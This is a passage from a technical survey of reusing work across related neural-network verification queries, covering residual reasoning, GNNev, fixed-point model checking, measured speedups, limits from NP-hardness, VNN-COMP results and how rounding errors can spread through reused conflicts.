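Residual reasoning reduced the number of timeouts by 18% and the number of visited states by about 21%. But the search visited only seven states on average, so there was little to prune. Recording and checking clauses also took an average of 82 seconds of the 885 spent on each query. Elboher and colleagues planned to write more efficient code for applying the clauses, which could reduce this time.

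The experiment did not include Marabou without abstraction. In 2019, plain Marabou solved 893 of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries with a 20-hour limit, while AR⁴ later solved 805 of 900 with a two-hour limit. The different limits rule out a direct comparison, so it is unclear whether residual reasoning makes abstraction a better choice than verifying the original network.

### What followed residual reasoning

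Residual reasoning was introduced in 2022, and a journal version, *On applying residual reasoning within neural network verification*, followed in 2024. Most work on abstraction since 2022 has improved other parts of the process. Better abstractions have brought larger speedups than reuse did. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way of abstracting and refining networks that was 11.6 to 26.6 times as fast as the most closely related earlier method. It cut verification time by up to 86.3% with Marabou and 78.0% with Planet.

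*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) changes the property being verified along with the network. If the abstract network's output is always at least 0.2 above the original's, proving that the abstract output stays below 1.2 is enough to show that the original stays below 1. The easier threshold produces fewer spurious counterexamples, so the solver should need fewer refinements. For convolutional networks, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) removes connections, along with any neurons that no longer reach the output, and restores them when a counterexample is spurious.

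*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) used abstraction to search for input features that guarantee a decision. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to produce checkable proofs for abstract networks. One part of each proof shows that the abstract network obeys the rule, and the other shows that the abstraction is sound. They describe the work as preliminary.

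Conflict reuse returned in 2026, when Elsaleh and colleagues added it to Marabou for narrower queries. Residual reasoning had reused lemmas across several runs of a complete branch-and-bound verifier four years earlier, although between different networks and under much stricter conditions. Elsaleh and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that no earlier work had done this.

### Adding the layers of a graph network one at a time

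A verifier can also simplify a query by leaving out constraints. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) does this for networks that make predictions about graphs, such as whether an account on a review site is fraudulent. Each layer computes new values for every node from the node's own values and the sum, maximum or mean of its neighbours' values. After three layers, the prediction for a node depends on nodes up to three steps away.

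Their verifier, GNNev, checks whether an attacker can change a prediction by altering node attributes or by adding and deleting edges. The user specifies which edges the attacker may change and how many changes are allowed, both in total and at each node. GNNev first computes bounds on every neuron, working forwards from the input. It then builds the query backwards:

1. It gives the solver only the last layer and the condition that another class scores at least as high as the predicted one. The values entering this layer may be anything within their bounds.
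2. If this problem has no solution, the prediction is robust and GNNev stops.
3. If there is a solution, GNNev adds the constraints of the layer before and calls the solver again.
4. If a solution still exists once every layer is included, it is a real attack.

The half of the two-input network with x4 inactive works the same way. The output layer and the interval bounds alone allow y to reach 0.32, so the query y ≥ 0.3 is still SAT. Adding the first layer lowers the maximum to 0.16, so the query becomes UNSAT. For the query y ≥ 0.35, the output layer and the interval bounds would have been enough to show UNSAT.

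The early problems can only prove robustness if the bounds are tight, so GNNev accounts for the attacker's budget when computing them. In one of the paper's examples, a node takes the maximum over three neighbours, whose values lie in [0, 1], [2, 3] and [3, 5]. The attacker may make one change, either deleting one of the last two edges or adding an edge to a node with values in [−3, 4] or [−2, 2]. A simple lower bound is the lowest value of any node, −3. But a single deletion always leaves a neighbour with a value of at least 2, so the maximum can't fall below 2.

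GNNev uses the same instance of the optimiser Gurobi for the whole series and keeps its cuts, which are extra inequalities that follow from the constraints and reduce the search space. Each new problem only adds constraints, so the old cuts remain valid for the same reason that learned clauses remain valid when a user adds clauses.

Leaving out early layers saves the most work when the network classifies a single node in a large graph. The first problem then includes only that node and its neighbours, while the full problem may include hundreds of nodes. When the network classifies a whole graph, every layer contains every node, so the early problems are smaller only because they have fewer layers.

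### How much the graph verifier gained

Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with SCIP-MPNN, an exact verifier that also uses an optimiser. SCIP-MPNN supports only sums and edge deletions, and it compares the predicted class with only one other class, so they restricted GNNev in the same way. Each task concerns a single node in the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, or a whole graph in the biochemical collections MUTAG and ENZYMES. The table shows results when an attacker may delete up to two edges and each task has a limit of 300 seconds.

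| Dataset (tasks) | SCIP-MPNN: solved, average time | GNNev: solved, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Cora (2,708) | 2,708, 13.9 s | 2,708, 5.1 s |
| CiteSeer (3,312) | 3,307, 9.6 s | 3,312, 6.8 s |
| MUTAG (188) | 167, 111.6 s | 185, 37.9 s |
| ENZYMES (600) | 491, 121.5 s | 495, 106.2 s |

GNNev did not always perform best. On CiteSeer with a budget of 50 deletions, it solved 3,295 tasks, while SCIP-MPNN solved 3,305. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a newer verifier, RobLight, is faster than GNNev. RobLight uses branch and bound with bound propagation and handles only changes to edges.

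One experiment measured the effect of incremental solving in GNNev by giving Gurobi the complete problem at once. Across sum, max and mean aggregation on Cora and CiteSeer, the average time was 4% to 32% longer without incremental solving. For sum aggregation on Cora it was 17% longer, whereas SCIP-MPNN took 2.7 times as long as GNNev on that dataset. Most of GNNev's lead over SCIP-MPNN therefore probably comes from other differences between the tools.

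The benefit depended on whether the prediction was robust. On robust predictions, the incremental version was faster more often in all six combinations of dataset and aggregation, including on 82% of the tasks for mean aggregation on CiteSeer. Liu and colleagues do not list the remaining tasks separately, but subtracting the robust cases from the totals shows that the one-step version was faster more often in all six combinations, 3,970 times to 2,104 overall. The method's design would suggest this, because it can confirm an attack only after adding the last layer, which makes the earlier calls extra work.

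The ablation also doesn't show whether keeping Gurobi's state helped. Unlike the one-step version, the incremental version starts with smaller problems and carries cuts from one problem to the next. If the last layer alone is enough to prove robustness, there is no later problem in which to use the cuts. Solving the same series with a fresh copy of Gurobi for each problem would separate the two effects.

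GNNev also shows how exact answers can be useful. In a dataset of Amazon accounts, it found that changing only the username's length, to a value from 1 to 10, could change the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes tested on a network that used mean aggregation.

### An early attempt with fixed-point arithmetic

In *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020) checked the program that runs a network, including its rounding. Many small devices use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits after the point. For example, at x = 0.749 and y = 0.498, ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y) is exactly 2.745, which satisfies a rule requiring at least 2.7. With six binary digits after the point, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64 and the result is about 2.69, which breaks the rule. A proof about real numbers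 therefore may not hold for the deployed program.

The paper's method is incremental bounded model checking. It unrolls the program's loops k times, uses an SMT solver to search for a violation, and increases k until it finds one or has unrolled every loop completely. Before unrolling, it computes a range for each program variable and adds these ranges as assumptions. The paper doesn't describe transferring learned clauses from one value of k to the next, so "incremental" refers to the growing bound.

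Modelling every bit made verification slow. Sena and colleagues looked for adversarial images for a network with 19 hidden and output neurons that recognises vowels in images of 5 × 5 pixels. They found one in 18 of 21 cases, and the average run took about 47 hours. The precomputed ranges had almost no effect on these times, but they cut the average time for a simpler task, measuring how many neurons a set of test images exercises, from about 25 minutes to about 15.

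### Why the earlier work remains valid

The three methods make different changes between queries, and so they need different arguments for reuse.

| Method | What changes | What the solver keeps | Why it remains valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual reasoning | a merged neuron becomes two, with new weights | clauses from refuted branches | the output can only fall, and the branches must match |
| GNNev | the solver receives another layer's constraints | Gurobi's cuts | new constraints only remove solutions |
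| Fixed-point model checking | the program's loops run for more steps | ranges of program variables | the ranges hold for every run of the program |

GNNev has the simplest argument because it never changes a constraint the solver has already used. It could also use push and pop, without popping anything until the next task. Residual reasoning replaces old equations, so it needs a condition on later layers that may be hard to meet.

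The methods also differ in how thorough the earlier searches were. Residual reasoning, GNNev and the search for a robustness radius never have work from a completed UNSAT proof to reuse. In bounded model checking, every new query follows an UNSAT answer, so the solver has always searched the shorter version completely. That may be one reason keeping learned clauses worked so well on Een and Sörensson's circuits.

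## How large are the gains in practice, and what limits them?

Most measured speedups from reuse are between 1.3 and 4 times. A few are much larger, and some queries become slower. The table compares the main results, and a value below 1 means that reuse slowed the solver.

| System | What changes | Benchmark | Network size | Baseline | Speedup and measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with conflict reuse, Elsaleh and colleagues | smaller radius | MNIST | 512 ReLUs | Marabou | 1.35, mean time |
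| Marabou with conflict reuse | half the input region | spacecraft docking | 4 inputs | Marabou | 1.92, mean time |
| DeepInc, Yang and colleagues | weights, by up to 5% | ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs | Marabou | 2.0, total time |
| IVAN, Ugare and colleagues | quantized weights | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 512 to 9,508 ReLUs | branch and bound with linear programs | 2.4, geometric mean |
| IVAN | quantized weights | ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs | RefineZono | 3.8, geometric mean |
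| Olive, greedy | pruned or quantized weights | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 2 layers and up | branch and bound | 1.75 to 34.9, average for each network |
| SYMPHONY, UNSAT | larger radius | image classifier | 512 ReLUs | SYMPHONY | 8.8, mean time |
| SYMPHONY, SAT | different radius | image classifier | 512 ReLUs | SYMPHONY | 0.19, mean time |
| GNNev | one more layer's constraints | Cora, CiteSeer | graph networks | GNNev in one step | 1.04 to 1.32, mean time |

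### Why the speedups can't be ranked

The same runs can yield very different average speedups, depending on how the average is taken. Suppose reuse slows one query from 1 second to 2 and cuts another from 100 seconds to 25. The total time falls by a factor of 3.7, because the slow query dominates it. The geometric mean of the two speedups, 0.5 and 4, is only 1.4, because it gives both queries equal weight. A ratio of mean times equals the ratio of total times if both versions average over the same queries. These two ratios measure the computing time saved over a whole batch, while the geometric mean describes the speedup on a typical query.

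IVAN also achieves larger speedups on harder queries. On the fully connected MNIST network with 16-bit weights, it reduced total time by a factor of 4.43, but 83 of the queries had speedups below 1.2. Those 83 queries took IVAN only about 16 seconds in total. Ugare and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 3.1 for queries that took the baseline more than 10 seconds, compared with 2.4 for all queries.

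The choice of queries also affects some measures more than others. Adding back the 189 docking queries that Elsaleh and colleagues left out, each of which took at most 5 seconds, would lower the ratio of mean times only from 1.92 to about 1.88. The geometric mean of the speedups would fall further. If each of the other 491 queries had sped up by a factor of exactly 1.92, the geometric mean over all 680 would be 1.6.

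Speedups can't be measured exactly on queries that time out. IVAN solved two queries in 90.6 and 95.8 seconds that its baseline could not finish in 100. The true speedup on these queries could be 1.1x or 100x, and Ugare and colleagues leave them out of the calculation. If timeouts are instead counted as finishing at the limit, a low limit tends to understate the gain on hard queries that only the incremental solver finishes, because the baseline might have needed far longer, and to overstate it when only the baseline finishes.

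The baselines differ too, and a slow one such as SYMPHONY leaves more time to save.

### Paying for the first run

The speedups for DeepInc and IVAN compare only the runs on the modified network. Both tools also need the record of a complete run on the original network, and somebody has to pay for that run. Suppose it takes time T, and so would each of k later runs without reuse. If reuse makes the later runs s times as fast, the speedup for the whole series is

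(k + 1) / (1 + k/s)

| Speedup of each later run (s) | 1 later run | 10 later runs | 100 later runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (DeepInc, all queries) | 1.33 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 2.4 (IVAN, image classifiers) | 1.41 | 2.13 | 2.37 |
| 3.8 (IVAN, ACAS Xu) | 1.58 | 3.03 | 3.70 |
| 42 (DeepInc, SAT queries) | 1.95 | 8.88 | 29.9 |

If only one incremental run follows the initial full run, the overall speedup stays below 2, however fast the second run is. The overall speedup approaches DeepInc's 42-fold gain on SAT queries only after many incremental runs.

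The formula assumes that the user would have verified the original network anyway. That may be true of a repair, where an engineer has already found a fault in the original. But a developer who quantizes a network before deploying it may care only about the quantized version. The first run then adds to the total time, and the speedup falls to k/(1 + k/s). With s = 2, the first run and one later run together take 1.5 times as long as verifying the quantized network directly. The two approaches take the same time with two later runs, and the incremental one is faster only from the third.

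Recording the search can also slow the first run. If it adds a fraction r to the running time, the denominator becomes 1 + r + k/s. Storing a list of splits takes little time, but writing detailed proofs takes longer. Isac and colleagues found that writing proofs in the Alethe format added between 18% and 60% to Marabou's average time on UNSAT queries, depending on the benchmark. With s = 2 and one later run, an overhead of 50% would cancel the whole gain.

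The speedups for conflict reuse in Marabou don't need this correction because Elsaleh and colleagues timed whole tasks. Their averages already include the first query, which has nothing to reuse, and this is partly why they look modest next to the speedups for changed weights.

### Why reuse can't always help

No method of reuse can be fast on every pair of similar queries, unless P = NP. The argument starts from any query that asks whether a network's output y can reach a threshold t. Interval arithmetic finds an upper bound M on y in a single pass through the layers. Lowering the output bias by more than M − t gives a new network whose output can't reach t. The same interval calculation proves this, so the search tree has only one node. In the two-input example, M is 1.28 and t is 0.3. Lowering the bias by 1 reduces the upper bound to 0.28, so the query is UNSAT at the root.

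Building the easy network and its proof takes polynomial time. If an incremental method could always get from that proof to the answer for the original network in polynomial time, the two steps together would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

Allowing only small changes doesn't avoid this. We can add a neuron that always outputs 1, connect it to the output with a weight w, and subtract w from the output bias. These additions cancel, so the network computes the same function. But reducing that weight by 1% lowers the output by 0.01w, and w can be arbitrarily large.

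The argument also covers narrower queries, even though old conflicts remain valid there. Lowering the threshold until every input is a counterexample gives a broader query. The solver answers it after evaluating the network once, so it learns no conflicts that the original, narrower query could reuse.

Reoptimization is the general task of solving one instance of a problem when the solution to a similar instance is already known. Theoretical computer scientists have shown that many NP-hard problems remain hard in this setting, using the same kind of argument, which starts from an easy instance and modifies it into a hard one. Elsaleh and colleagues point to similar results for algorithms that maintain information about a changing graph, where general updates can force substantial recomputation.

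In these constructions, the first run does almost no work, so there is almost nothing to reuse. The speedups in the table come from cases where the first run was long and its record contains many refuted branches.

### What the competition rewards

Reuse also has to compete with faster verification from scratch, which the annual competition measures. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, which the organisers ran on 3,618 queries.

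α,β-CROWN won in 2026. Vibecheck came second. Its developers had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months, and it includes a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. NeuralSAT entered only the regular track, while the three tools above it entered every benchmark, so its place may partly reflect how many benchmarks it attempted. It remains the only leading entrant built around clause learning.

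SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, finished ninth. It searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation. Because it never splits, every proof it finds has a search tree with one node, and an incremental verifier could save nothing there by reusing splits or conflicts. Ladner and colleagues note that benchmarks such a tool can solve almost completely have become too easy to measure progress.

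No track rewards reusing work from earlier queries. The rules define an instance as one network, one property and one time limit, and a correct answer earns 10 points whether or not the tool has seen a similar query before. Speed earns no bonus, so a faster solver gains points only on queries it would otherwise not have finished within the limit.

The benchmarks nevertheless contain many related queries:

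- The traffic-sign benchmark tests five radii around each of three images for each of its three networks. A conflict from the largest radius would hold for the other four. (These networks use sign functions instead of ReLUs, but a sign function also has two phases.)
- CERSYVE provides two networks for each control task, one before and one after fine-tuning, with the same properties to verify. DeepInc and IVAN address this situation.
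- ReluSplitter takes existing queries and rewrites their networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. The benchmark includes both versions, so a solver that knew how they were related could copy the answer from one to the other.

Competition results therefore don't show whether a tool can exploit such relationships. One entrant, SobolBox, does carry information across runs by caching its sample points and the output bounds it has computed. It came twelfth, and its UNSAT answers are not proofs, because it looks for violations by sampling and can miss one.

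The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows a single query to refer to several networks. Benchmarks can now include VeryDiff's task of finding how an original network and its modified version differ. Each comparison is still an isolated query, and tools get no credit for using an earlier proof.

### Does a factor of two matter?

Someone who only wants an answer quickly may gain more from changing solver than from adding reuse to Marabou. Isac and colleagues ran three verifiers on the same 180 ACAS Xu queries, using machines without graphics processors. The version of Marabou they ran writes proofs in its own format. The times below are averages over the queries that every method solved.

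| Verifier | Queries solved | Average time, UNSAT | Average time, SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 127 | 366 s | 328 s |
| PICID, without parallel solving | 137 | 226 s | 241 s |
| NeuralSAT | 180 | 49 s | 102 s |

NeuralSAT was 7.5 times as fast as Marabou on the UNSAT queries. If reuse doubled Marabou's speed, it would still take almost four times as long as NeuralSAT takes without reuse. The averages leave out the 53 queries that Marabou failed to solve within 90 minutes, so they probably understate the difference. However, this version of Marabou writes proofs, and a version that doesn't should be faster.

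NeuralSAT ran without a graphics processor in this comparison, which suggests that much of the gap comes from better algorithms. Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's speed to incomplete methods, which can answer a query without a long search but make detailed proofs harder to produce. Graphics processors would widen the gap on networks large enough to run efficiently on them.

A gain from reuse could still matter to users who can't switch verifiers. PICID's proofs are easier to check independently than NeuralSAT's, and an engineer who needs such proofs has few alternatives. Reuse could also be added to a fast verifier, since the soundness argument of Elsaleh and colleagues applies to any branch-and-bound solver. The gains from reuse and from a faster verifier would not necessarily multiply. Better bounds refute more nodes before the solver checks its old conflicts, so fewer nodes are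 left for those conflicts to prune. Better bounds also shrink the search tree, and IVAN gained little or nothing on queries with small trees.

The value of a twofold speedup also depends on the time limit. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the Challenging Certified Training benchmark for 2026, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, after almost 35 days of computing in total. Doubling the speed would settle only the timed-out queries that need between 1,000 and 2,000 seconds. If most of the 2,994 need days, it would make little difference to the number solved.

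### What complete verifiers handle now

The networks in the 2026 competition range from synthetic ones with about 100 parameters, which encode small Boolean formulas, to VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. By comparison, an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. A network's inclusion means only that tools may attempt it. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the 18 queries about VGGNet16 let a single pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary. The image generators in another benchmark have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

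The Challenging Certified Training benchmark gives a better idea of what is feasible. Its convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet were trained with methods that make robustness easier to prove. On one CIFAR-10 network, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66% of the test images and timed out on 6.6%. A wider version of the same network classified more images correctly, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 60% and timed out on 14%. Because of the timeouts, these results don't show which network is more robust.

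The transformers used to test verifiers are still small. The vision transformer benchmark contains two networks, one with two layers and one with three, each with three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters. Both use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the queries allow each colour value to change by only 1/255. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT all attempted this benchmark.

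The competition involves language models only indirectly. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns sentences into vectors, and the verifier checks a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes those vectors as input. One of the benchmark's tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A proof covers every vector in a box around the known phrasings of a question, but not the language model that produces the vectors.

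None of the timed experiments on reuse in the table involved a transformer. Transformers contain functions such as softmax, which do not have two linear phases to split on. α,β-CROWN handles them by splitting the range of a neuron's value instead. Conflicts found from these splits could still be reused in a narrower query, because an input gives each neuron the same value in both queries. Ugare and colleagues expect IVAN's method to extend to smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, but they tested it only on ReLUs.

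### How a rounding error can outlast its run

A solver that reuses conflicts treats them as facts, so a mistake in one run can cause wrong answers in later ones. Suppose a verifier asks whether the two-input network can reach y ≥ 0.16 and examines the half with x4 inactive first. The largest y there is exactly 0.16, at the corner (−1, −1). If rounding lowers the computed bound to 0.1599999, the verifier refutes this half and records the false conflict {x4 inactive}. It then finds the corner (1, −1), where y is 1.28, and correctly returns SAT.

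That answer doesn't reveal the mistake, because evaluating the network at (1, −1) confirms the counterexample and the refuted half no longer seems to matter. If the next query fixes x1 at −1 and lets x2 vary between −1 and −0.9, it inherits the conflict because it is narrower. Throughout the new region, x4 is at most zero and therefore inactive, so the solver returns UNSAT at the root. The correct answer is SAT, because the region includes (−1, −1).

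The danger is greatest for the conflicts worth reusing, because they come from queries that ended in SAT or a timeout, and proof-producing verifiers normally don't keep proofs of the refuted branches in those cases. PICID, for example, deletes all its proof information once it finds a counterexample. To reuse conflicts safely, it would have to keep each conflict's proof and check it before passing the conflict on.

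On ACAS Xu, PICID took 631 seconds on average to solve an UNSAT query, and the proof checker Carcara took another 503 seconds to check the proof. If checking the conflicts from the first run took a similar share of the time, it would add about 80% to that run. If each later run were twice as fast (s = 2), a series with only one later run would then be slower overall than one without reuse. With ten later runs, the overall speedup would fall from 1.83 to 1.62.

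DeepInc and IVAN are less exposed to errors from the earlier run because they use its search only to decide where to look. They compute new bounds for every leaf, so they recheck any leaf that the first run wrongly refuted. An old error alone therefore can't cause a wrong answer, although a rounding error in the new calculation still can. This protection disappears if the verifier uses a stored margin to skip leaves, since that margin may contain the old error.

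Rounding matters most when a query lies close to the boundary between SAT and UNSAT, and a search for a robustness radius moves towards that boundary. The 2026 competition changed its rules for such cases. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Now a counterexample must satisfy the original constraints exactly to count against a tool that answered UNSAT. If its input is valid but its output misses the constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still receives full points, but other tools lose no points.

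Even this rule doesn't define a single correct answer. The organisers evaluate each counterexample with a fixed version of a standard program, which also rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample may be valid in one implementation and invalid in another. An incorrect answer loses 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn. If queries share a pool of conflicts, one rounding error could lead to that penalty on several of them.
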